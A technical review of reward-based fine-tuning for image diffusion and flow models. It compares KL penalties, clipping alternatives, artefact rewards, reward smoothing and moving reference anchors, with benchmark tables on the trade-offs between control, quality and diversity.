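Gao and colleagues found that in language models a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. By contrast, Liu and colleagues argue that in image models a suitable penalty preserves image quality and reaches the same high reward as unpenalised training, though training takes longer.

The main evidence against early stopping is the pair of GenEval models with equal control and very different DeQA scores, but it doesn't quite show that early stopping would have failed. The penalty slowed the early part of training, so the unpenalised model may have come close to a GenEval score of 0.95 well before its final checkpoint, while its image quality was still mostly intact. A fair comparison would use the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach 0.95. The published learning curves plot the reward at each training step but not DeQA, so they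 don't show the image quality at that checkpoint.

The formula for the penalised optimum suggests why a KL penalty and early stopping might differ here. At β = 0.004, the reward gap of 0.25 between three giraffes and four multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring count by e^62.5, or about 10²⁷, so a penalty this weak can hardly hold back control. But where images earn the same reward, even a weak penalty is the only consistent force, and it pulls the model back towards the source. Early stopping limits useful and useless movement alike. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the harm came from answers that the proxy scored too highly, and for those answers the penalty and the reward pull in opposite directions. If this explanation is right, a KL penalty should beat early stopping when fidelity is lost through drift, but have little advantage when the model is exploiting the scorer's errors.

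The KL penalty looks less favourable when methods are compared at the same diversity. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt. It measured diversity with a version of the Inception Score, which rises with both clarity and variety, and compared rewards at a diversity of 1.285. The source model had a reward of 0.3565 and a diversity of 1.307. When DPOK's diversity had fallen to 1.285, its reward was only 0.3582. The paper's own method, which discards unpromising images partway through denoising and branches the promising ones, reached 0.3800 with a KL penalty, and the paper reports that it did better still without one. The diversity measure has a very narrow range and partly reflects quality, so this is weak evidence about variety alone, but it does count against the idea that a KL penalty always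 improves the trade-off between reward and diversity.

The final rewards in Liu and colleagues' three pairs of models support their account of the penalty's drawback. The penalised models scored 0, 0.01 and 0.10 lower than the unpenalised ones. *GARDO* (2025) attributes the slower learning to the source model, which is usually far from optimal, so a fixed penalty keeps pulling the trained model back towards its old mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs on certain prompts, which longer training would not obviously fix.

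### Measuring each step exactly

Besides any KL penalty, Flow-GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the model. Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, argue that clipping is poorly suited to flow models because it relies on the probability ratio for a single sampled step, which depends heavily on the random noise in that step. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of √(2 · KL). When the true divergence is 0.5 nats, the ratio typically lies between about 0.2 and 1.6, so a clipping range such as 0.8 to 1.2 rejects many updates because of the sampled noise.

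Flow-DPPO instead uses the exact divergence between two Gaussian steps, which requires no extra computation. It blocks an update only if the step has already moved too far from that of the model that generated the batch and the update would push it further.

Ping and colleagues tested this on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval with 800 test prompts. To see how training affected images outside the benchmark, they computed two preference scores, PickScore and HPSv2, on a separate set of prompts. The table gives results for FLUX.2 klein, a 9-billion-parameter flow model, trained on the GenEval2 reward alone. Flow-CPS is a version of Flow-GRPO with a less noisy sampler, and GRPO-Guard re-centres the ratios before clipping them.

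| Algorithm | GenEval2 | PickScore, other prompts | HPSv2, other prompts | KL from source (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.17 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 21.15 | 0.267 | 0.24 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.77 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 1.07 |

The four models' control scores are within 2.4 points of each other, so their fidelity can be compared directly. The further a model had moved from the source model, the lower its PickScore, and only GRPO-Guard ended with a lower PickScore than the source. Flow-CPS uses a different sampler, so its KL figure is not strictly comparable. Most of the movement in GRPO-Guard and Flow-GRPO was evidently unnecessary, because Flow-DPPO achieved slightly more control while moving less than a quarter as far. Preference scores rose at first under every algorithm and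 fell later, so stopping GRPO-Guard earlier might have preserved some of its quality but reduced its control.

The trade-off barely appears with another source model, FLUX.1-dev. Flow-DPPO with the less noisy sampler raised GenEval2 from 23.3 to 91.6, while PickScore on the other prompts stayed at 21.91 and HPSv2 went from 0.304 to 0.305. But neither PickScore nor HPSv2 measures variety.

### Training on control alone or on several rewards

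Ping and colleagues also trained models on four rewards with equal weight: GenEval2, CLIP's measure of agreement with the prompt, PickScore and HPSv2. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the preference scores again computed on separate prompts:

| Training | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | KL from source (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 | 0 |
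| Flow-GRPO, control only | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 | 2.34 |
| Flow-DPPO, control only | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 | 1.16 |
| Flow-GRPO, four rewards | 39.9 | 22.07 | 0.349 | 3.81 |
| Flow-DPPO, four rewards | 48.1 | 22.58 | 0.360 | 2.49 |

Adding the other rewards lowered the control score by 17 points for Flow-GRPO and 31 for Flow-DPPO, and raised both preference scores well above the source model's. Flow-DPPO beat Flow-GRPO on all three scores in both settings. GRPO-Guard scored higher than Flow-DPPO on GenEval2 when trained on control alone, reaching 85.8 with a PickScore of 19.94.

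The models trained on four rewards moved further from the source than those trained on control alone, but people would probably prefer their pictures. Distance from the source is therefore a useful warning only when comparing models trained for the same purpose. The preference scores in the last two rows are also somewhat weaker evidence, because they were part of the reward. A model can learn to score well on PickScore whatever the prompt, and the collapsed PickScore model in Liu and colleagues' experiment had excellent preference scores.

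In a further test on FLUX.2 klein, Ping and colleagues added a KL penalty (β = 0.001) to training on the four rewards. The penalty limited an early surge in PickScore and HPSv2, and the model finished with a higher GenEval2 score than without it and no loss on the other rewards. These two preference scores are easier to raise, and the penalty seems to have kept them from dominating the early updates. Stopping the unpenalised run early could match this result only if its GenEval2 score had been higher at some earlier point than at the end.

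## How the choice of reward changes what an image model loses

Ping and colleagues compared training on control alone with training on four rewards together. Hong and colleagues studied the effect of the reward more systematically, training the autoregressive generator Janus-Pro with a different reward in each of four runs:

- an object detector, Grounding DINO, which checks for the objects in the prompt
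- ORM, a language model that accepts images and was fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS, the preference score built on CLIP
- the detector and HPS together.

The prompts came from *T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which had trained Janus-Pro on several such rewards at once, with a KL penalty. In its version of the detector reward, a prompt for two dogs earns credit only if the detector finds exactly two. For a prompt about position, the arrangement of the objects counts for 60% of the reward and their presence for 40%.

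Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. Hong and colleagues tracked the three scores used as rewards and five others: the Aesthetic Score, PickScore, DeQA, UnifiedReward, and VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture shows what the prompt describes.

| Training reward | Rose | Fell | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector or ORM | The training reward | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simpler scenes centred on the objects |
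| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Detector score, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours |
| Detector and HPS | Both rewards, moderately | No clear pattern | Colours still over-saturated |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS run did worst, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

Hong and colleagues treat all of these mismatches as reward hacking. That description fits the HPS run, because HPS is meant to reflect what people want from a prompt, yet the score rose while the images matched their prompts less well. The detector run is less clear, because the detector is correct when it finds a dog in an image of one against a plain background. A KL penalty prevented damage in Flow-GRPO, but this experiment varied only the reward, so it can't show how much of the damage a penalty would have prevented here.

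The effect of a reward also depends on the source model. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained two inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture, with HPSv2 as the reward. BrushNet's pictures, which were already vibrant, became too bright and detailed, while FLUX.1 Fill's plain pictures improved. PickScore gives higher scores to dim light and muted colours, so it suited BrushNet better.

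### Artefacts that the rewards don't notice

Some faults appeared under every reward. Hong and colleagues show bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were made for the same prompt, but only one had artefacts. A scorer was given 1 for rating the clean picture higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for rating the flawed one higher.

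| Scorer | Accuracy | Clean higher | Flawed higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Detector | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

Random guessing would pick the clean picture between 87 and 115 times out of 202 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA fall within that range. The Aesthetic Score falls below it, so it tended to rate the flawed pictures higher.

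The detector has a different weakness. It can still recognise a racket with a bent frame, and it gave the two pictures the same score in 71% of pairs. When the scores differed, the clean picture scored higher 78% of the time.

When a clean picture and a flawed one receive the same reward, GRPO doesn't favour either. If a clean racket and a bent one both score 1 in a group that averages 0.5, the update makes both more likely. A KL penalty doesn't help, since it only preserves the source model's odds between them. A reward that doesn't measure artefacts will therefore leave them about as common among successful pictures as before, unless something else about those pictures raises their score.

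One of the published pairs shows how combining two rewards can make this worse. For "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", the detector gave both pictures 0.4, while HPS gave the clean one 0.3293 and the flawed one 0.3362. When the detector scores tie, HPS alone determines the ranking. In a group of just these two pictures, GRPO would divide by the standard deviation and turn the 0.007 gap into advantages of +1 for the flawed picture and −1 for the clean one. This may be one reason why training on both rewards still produced the over-saturated colours that HPS scores highly.

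Scores from ArtifactReward, the scorer in the last row, did not rise meaningfully during training under any of the existing rewards, so training failed to remove the artefacts. These results don't show that training created them, and some may have come from the source model.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from Qwen2.5-VL, an existing vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and improved only the question they gave it, which at first was whether the image contained artefacts that looked unrealistic. An automatic procedure then found pictures for which the model gave wrong answers, used a language model to suggest possible faults in the question, and generated new versions. It kept the versions that best predicted human labels on about 200 pictures, then repeated the process. One resulting question covers irregular lighting,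 object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

The reward is the model's probability of answering "no", meaning no artefacts, as a share of its probability of answering either "yes" or "no":

R = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If p(no) is 0.6 and p(yes) is 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The clean picture of the shoes and chair scored 0.75 and the flawed one 0.27. The flawed picture scored slightly higher on HPS, but adding ArtifactReward at equal weight would easily put the clean one ahead.

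A continuous score matters here because small vision-language models often miss artefacts when they have to answer yes or no. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pictures with obvious defects. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B reported a defect in fewer than 1% of the flawed pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one in 99%, but correctly located and described the defect in only 53%, and it also reported defects in half of the real photographs. A model that nearly always answers "no" can still be useful for GRPO if its probability of "no" is lower for flawed pictures than for sound ones.

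The accuracy of 0.80 may be an overestimate, because Hong and colleagues don't make clear whether the pictures used to tune the question were also among the 202 test pairs.

They then added ArtifactReward to each training run and tested the models on *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts that describe their subject without naming it, such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o rates each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

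| Training reward | Match, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic, 1B | Match, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetic, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Detector + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
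| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |

1B and 7B are the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. ArtifactReward raised realism in every run, by 0.06 to 0.19. It also raised the match with the prompt in every run shown, so at least in this setting, fidelity improved without a loss of control.

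When the other reward was HPS, however, the aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547 in the smaller model and from 0.653 to 0.582 in the larger one. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less saturated colours, a change many people would not mind.

The gains in realism are slightly circular, because ArtifactReward uses one vision-language model to check whether a picture looks unrealistic and WISE uses another to make a similar check. The improvement in prompt match is more independent evidence, but it is smaller. Hong and colleagues did not have people compare the trained models.

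### When measures of quality disagree

The WISE results seem to contradict the scores tracked during training. Training the 1B model with the detector as the reward lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA. Yet on WISE, the trained model scored higher than the source model for both realism (0.410 against 0.355) and aesthetic quality. Every trained 1B model scored higher than the source model on realism.

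The larger model does not follow this pattern. Its realism fell from 0.547 to 0.517 with the detector as the reward and to 0.475 with HPS. Hong and colleagues also tested the same models with LMM4LMM's perception score, which covers clarity, authenticity and aesthetics, and EvalAlign's faithfulness score, which measures how closely the content of a picture matches reality.

| Judge | Source, 1B | Detector, 1B | HPS, 1B | Source, 7B | Detector, 7B | HPS, 7B |
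|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.517 | 0.475 |
| LMM4LMM perception | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.436 |
| EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.783 | 0.757 | 0.869 | 0.896 | 0.854 |

Detector training appears to harm the larger model when measured by WISE but to help it when measured by EvalAlign. HPS training harmed the larger model on all three measures, though by very different amounts. Some of the smaller gaps could be noise, since Hong and colleagues give no error bars.

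The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. DeQA rates low-level flaws such as blur. WISE gives its top realism mark only to a picture that could pass for a photograph, and its bottom mark to one that is physically implausible and clearly artificial. If the source model draws a broken violin and the trained model draws a plausible one against a dull background, realism can rise while the Aesthetic Score falls.

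This would also explain why the two model sizes differ. The small model starts with low realism, probably because it often fails to draw a coherent object, and rewarding recognisable objects fixes some of these failures. The larger model has fewer such failures to fix, so the losses in colour and detail matter more. Hong and colleagues did not test this explanation. Comparing realism only on prompts where both the source and trained models drew the right object could test it.

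The prompts may also matter, since a model can get worse at the scenes it was trained on and still improve on WISE's indirect prompts. GPT-4o also rates match, realism and aesthetic quality in a single answer, so a good match may raise the realism score it gives. That can't be the whole explanation, because detector training raised the larger model's match score while lowering its realism score.

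Preference scores can be misleading even for real photographs. *Position* (2025), which argues against rewarding one universal standard of beauty, compared 2,928 photographs in deliberately unconventional styles with clean generated pictures that ignored those styles. Although the prompt for each pair specified the photograph's style, HPSv3, a later version of HPS, strongly favoured the clean pictures. A rise in a preference score may therefore mean that a picture has become more polished, even when the prompt specified the opposite.

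### Combining control and preference

Training with only a control reward or only a preference reward can worsen what the other reward measures, but combining the two can improve both measures. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a control reward based on a checklist. A language model splits each prompt into yes/no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each picture. If the prompt specifies a red hat and the picture has no hat, the question about the hat's colour also counts as failed.

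On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on HPSv3 alone raised that score by 33% and lowered the checklist score by about 14%. On FLUX.1-dev, they compared three runs:

| Training reward | Change in checklist score | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | −1.1% | not given here |
| Checklist | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both | +10.5% | +3.5% |

The run trained on both rewards raised the checklist score more than the run trained on the checklist reward alone. Ban and colleagues standardised each reward within its group of pictures before adding the two. Suppose the preference scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the checklist scores have one of 0.05. In a plain sum, a typical difference in preference score would count ten times as much as a typical difference in checklist score, but after standardising they count equally.

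*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers used a very weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001) and had Gemini 3.5 Flash choose between pictures from the trained and source models. Training with their own preference reward alone, which was built from about 5 million human votes, gave a 51% win rate against the source model. Training with a checklist alone gave 37%, and the pictures had washed-out detail and missing scenery. Combining the two gave 59%.

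A third reward, for leaving out things the user didn't ask for, raised the win rate to 64% when it applied only to prompts that called for strict adherence. When it applied to every prompt, the win rate was 60%, and the model removed harmless background detail.

This work also raises a question about ArtifactReward, which earns a model credit for avoiding flaws. Ban and colleagues built detectors for two faults that appeared in training, garbled text and unwanted photorealism, and tried two ways of using them. Adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward gave a win rate of 53%. Using them as a veto gave 63%. The veto replaces the standardised preference score z of a flagged picture with

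min(z, 0)

A flagged picture with a preference score of +1.2 gets a reward of 0, while one with a score of −0.5 gets −0.5. An unflagged picture gets no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by passing the detectors' checks.

The veto was better than the added reward but no better than leaving out the detectors, which gave 64%. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the veto gave 66%. In blind votes by users, this averaged model scored 69 Elo points above the source model, equivalent to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. It is unclear whether a veto would also improve on ArtifactReward's added score, because the two projects targeted different faults in different models.

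### Smoothing the reward

When training follows a reward's derivatives back to the pixels, it can find tiny changes that raise the score without making the picture look better. Researchers know the same weakness in image classifiers, where an invisible change to a photograph can alter the predicted label. Work on emotional speech has tried to make the reward model itself more robust. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, leave the reward model unchanged and train on the lowest reward near each picture:

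smoothed reward = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) − ρ · ‖∇r(x)‖

Here δ is a small change to the picture x, ρ limits its size, and ‖∇r(x)‖ is the steepness of the reward at x. Suppose picture A has a reward of 0.30 and a steepness of 2, and picture B has a reward of 0.29 and a steepness of 0.5. With ρ = 0.01, their smoothed rewards are 0.280 and 0.285, so B now scores higher because a small change can lower its reward less.

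The method moves the image one step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and computes the training gradient there. It does the same with a small shift to the generator's weights. The two shifts worked better together than separately.

Kim and Sim first checked whether steepness was related to reward hacking. While training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, they measured steepness by how far a small change could lower the reward. This drop had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. Since all three measures change as training proceeds, the correlations don't prove that steepness caused PickScore and ImageReward to decline.

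They then added smoothing to four methods that follow the reward's derivatives. The table gives DrawBench scores without and with smoothing. Clark and colleagues' DRaFT here differentiates through only the last sampling step. AlignProp differentiates through a random number of final steps, and DRTune through a tenth of the steps, spaced evenly.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
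| Source model | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |

Without smoothing, DRaFT and AlignProp raised the training reward but lowered PickScore slightly below the source model's. With smoothing, all three scores rose for every method. The gains were smaller on newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3, where ReFL's PickScore was 22.38 without smoothing and 22.51 with it, compared with 22.45 for the source model.

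All three scores depend on the prompt, so they mix picture quality with control, and none of them measures diversity. Kim and Sim also ran a comparison with 17 human raters but say it was too small to be conclusive.

Smoothing also does not reliably keep the trained model close to the source model. It lowered the FID distance to the source model's pictures from 76.4 to 48.7 under ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 under DRTune.

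Smoothing the reward over nearby versions of an image should help most with errors that depend on fine pixel patterns. It won't discourage a hand with six fingers if the original reward gives high scores to that picture and every nearby version of it, because the smoothed reward will also be high. Only a reward that can detect the extra finger will discourage that error.

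## Anchors that are selective, moving or adjustable after training

If no reward detects a fault, only an anchor to the source model can still protect against it. This anchor is usually a KL penalty with a fixed source and a fixed coefficient. *GARDO* objects to this kind of penalty on two grounds. The model moves away from the source as it improves, so the penalty grows until it outweighs the reward and learning slows. And if the source is poor, staying near it may keep the model from discovering outputs that the source doesn't produce.

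### What a fixed penalty costs

In a counting experiment relevant to both objections, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO to draw one to nine objects, then tested it on ten and eleven. The table gives accuracy after 2,000 training steps.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
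| Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The penalty clearly slowed learning. But with β = 0.01, the model drew ten and eleven objects about as well as the model trained without a penalty, so this penalty did not stop it from going beyond its source. This is consistent with the formula for the penalised optimum. Suppose the prompt asks for ten objects, and drawing ten gets a reward of 1 while drawing nine gets 0.9. With β = 0.01, the optimum multiplies the source's odds of drawing ten rather than nine by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Training can therefore make an output common even if the source draws it only once in a hundred attempts.

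*GARDO* also objects that the penalised optimum keeps the source's odds between equally rewarded outputs. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim, because someone who wants to preserve the source's natural mix of pictures would use the penalty for this reason.

A fixed penalty can even protect control. Zhang and Liu found that Flow-GRPO lowered the success rate by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty, and on one prompt with it. For "a white sandwich", the source model succeeded 28% of the time, the model trained without the penalty 3%, and the model trained with it 84%.

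Language-model researchers have also run into the speed problem, and some periodically replace the reference with the current model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that lowering β when the reward stagnates works less well than resetting the reference, which suggests resets do more than weaken the penalty.

### Penalising only the suspect images

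GARDO applies the KL penalty only to images whose proxy reward looks too good. Besides the proxy, such as text accuracy, two auxiliary rewards score every image: the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Training never maximises these two. They only help to calculate each image's uncertainty:

U(x) = w(proxy reward) − ½ · [w(Aesthetic Score) + w(ImageReward)]

Here w is the fraction of images in the batch that rank worse than x on that score. Ranks make the three scores comparable despite their different scales.

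Suppose an image in a batch of 24 has legible text on a smeared background. It beats 22 others on text accuracy, 3 on the Aesthetic Score and 5 on ImageReward, so its values of w are 0.92, 0.13 and 0.21, and U is 0.75. If the image were also attractive, and beat 18 others on the Aesthetic Score and 20 on ImageReward, U would be only 0.13.

The method starts by penalising the 10% of images with the highest U, about two in a group of 24. This share grows by a tenth if a batch's average U is higher than every average stored from the last 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth if the average is lower than all of them.

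As published, this adjustment can't detect growing disagreement between the rewards. Without ties, the values of w for any score in a batch of 24 average 23/48, so only ties can move the average U away from zero. The share stayed at around 10% in the published run, so the flaw may have had little effect.

The current model replaces the reference when the KL term exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 updates if that comes first. The algorithm also multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with features from DINOv3, an image network. If two images each have an advantage of 1 and their distances are 0.30 and 0.05, the more unusual one gets six times the credit. Negative advantages stay the same, so bad images get no credit for being unusual. The distances are usually well below 1, so the rule mostly reduces the credit for good images that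 resemble others.

### GARDO's results

In a test on artificial data, a small diffusion model first learned a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and was then trained with a reward that favoured several of them. Ordinary policy-gradient training failed to raise the reward when β was large and collapsed severely when β was small. GARDO reached the maximum reward and covered every high-reward cluster, including a central one that had a tenth of the others' density under the source. The diversity rule alone also found that cluster. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective would have kept it rare compared with the equally rewarded clusters, so GARDO gained variety here by departing from the source.

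The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, with quality and diversity measured on DrawBench:

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0.63 | 5.07 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
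| GARDO without the diversity rule | 0.95 | 5.01 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

At equal control, GARDO prevented most of the damage that training without a penalty caused. PickScore and HPSv3 are the most independent evidence because neither was used in training. Both ended slightly below the source model's scores. The Aesthetic Score is less independent because GARDO used it to help choose which images to penalise. The diversity measure uses the same DINOv3 features as the diversity rule, so the gain might be smaller if measured with another feature network.

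The ablation shows that the diversity rule improved quality as well as variety. It doesn't separate the effect of penalising only suspect images from that of resetting the reference. Another run kept GRPO without a penalty but stopped dividing rewards by their standard deviation, so tiny differences in reward no longer caused large updates. This raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

The comparison with the fixed penalty is less clear, because that model had much lower control. It was also trained without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the same β at least twice as strong relative to the reward. Liu and colleagues' model, trained with the division and a weaker fixed penalty, matched GARDO's 0.95. Its Aesthetic Score fell by 0.14 and its ImageReward rose by 0.16, while GARDO's rose by 0.02 and 0.12. GARDO's advantage over a well-chosen fixed penalty may therefore be mostly faster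 training.

Training on written words gave similar results. After 600 steps, GARDO's text accuracy was 0.92, compared with 0.93 without a penalty and 0.86 with a fixed penalty. Its HPSv3 was 9.75, close to the source's 9.70. By step 1,400, accuracy had risen to 0.96, but HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03.

### When the auxiliary rewards make the same mistake

The formula for U detects disagreement, so it can't detect an error that all three scorers share. Here is the earlier image again, which beats 22 of its group on text accuracy, with different errors by the auxiliary scorers:

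| Scorers fooled by the flaw | Others beaten on Aesthetic Score | Others beaten on ImageReward | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither auxiliary scorer | 3 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Aesthetic Score only | 21 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Both auxiliary scorers | 21 | 19 | 0.08 |

In the last case, the image would probably escape the penalty. This is a realistic risk, because both auxiliary scorers often gave the flawed picture a higher score in Hong and colleagues' test of artefacts. GARDO could also penalise a correct picture if the auxiliary scorers give it a low score for its unconventional style.

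Better auxiliary scorers would help, but they take time to run on every image. *GARDO* names its dependence on auxiliary scorers as its main limitation and leaves open whether the method can scale to video.

### What remains when the reference moves

Once GARDO has replaced its reference, nothing in its loss refers to the source model any longer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, calculate what repeated replacement does in an ideal case. Suppose each round of training reaches the penalised optimum and the result becomes the next reference. After K rounds, the distribution is

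π_K(x | c) ∝ π_source(x | c) · exp(K · r(x, c)/β)

K rounds with coefficient β give the same tilted distribution as a single round with coefficient β/K. In the apple example, one round at β = 0.5 leaves artefacts in 23% of the pictures with the right count. Five rounds, equivalent to one round at β = 0.1, raise that share to 60%, and ten rounds raise it to 92%. Each round stays close to its own reference, but the distance from the source keeps growing.

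GARDO resets its reference at least 20 times in 2,000 steps. Drift should accumulate much more slowly than in the formula, because the 100 or fewer updates between resets are unlikely to reach an optimum. But a moving reference limits only how fast the model drifts. Only GARDO's auxiliary scorers stay fixed, so the method mainly protects quality as they measure it. If the model gradually adopted a new style that both scorers rated highly, neither the penalty nor the quality scores would reveal the change.

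### DiffusionNFT and its moving copy

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) also relies on a moving reference. It adds fresh noise to finished images and trains the network to predict the velocity, as in pre-training. This removes the need for step probabilities and random sampling, and made training up to 25 times as efficient as with Flow-GRPO.

*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out how the method uses good and bad images together. Let v_θ be the trained network's prediction and v_old the prediction of an earlier copy. With a constant m, the method forms two combinations:

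v⁺ = (1 − m) · v_old + m · v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + m) · v_old − m · v_θ

Training moves v⁺ and v⁻ towards the image's true velocity, weighting v⁺ by r and v⁻ by 1 − r, where r is the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m = 1, v_old is 0.4 and the true velocity is 1. If r = 1, the best value of v_θ is 1. If r = 0, it is −0.2, which is equally far from 0.4 in the opposite direction, so the network learns to move away from low-reward images.

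Zhu and colleagues prove that if the copy is held fixed, the ideal result is the copy's distribution multiplied by exp(2r/m). DiffusionNFT therefore has an implicit KL penalty relative to the copy. In practice the copy follows the trained model, so the tilt accumulates here too.

*GARDO* tested its anchor on this algorithm as well:

| Training | Steps | GenEval | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
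| None (source model) | – | 0.63 | 5.07 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| DiffusionNFT, no penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Fixed penalty, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 5.23 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

GARDO had the best scores of the trained models in every column, and its quality scores were higher than the source's. But diversity fell by a third, whereas it had risen with GRPO. The diversity rule evidently doesn't preserve diversity equally well under every algorithm.

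### Centered reward distillation

In centered reward distillation, Zhu and colleagues use a moving copy for learning and add a fixed anchor to limit the total drift. Under the tilted distribution, an image's reward equals β times its log-ratio, log(π*/π_ref), plus β · log Z. Nobody can calculate Z for an image model, but it is the same for every image made from one prompt. If two images have rewards of 1.0 and 0.4 and β is 1, their log-ratios should differ by 0.6, whatever Z is. The method subtracts the group average from both the rewards and the log-ratios, then trains the model to make the results match. It estimates each log-ratio by comparing how well the trained network and a slowly moving copy predict the velocity of the re-noised image.

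The fixed anchor is the source model with classifier-free guidance, which image models normally depend on and which exaggerates the difference between predictions with and without the prompt. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Anchors Shift the Target* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63 on GenEval and 0.92 on ImageReward with guidance, but only 0.28 and −0.50 without it. A penalty for departing from the unguided model would therefore pull the trained model towards poor pictures.

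The strength of the penalty depends on the image's reward rᵢ before normalisation, on a scale from 0 to 1:

penalty for image i = rᵢ · β · ‖v_θ − v_guided source‖²

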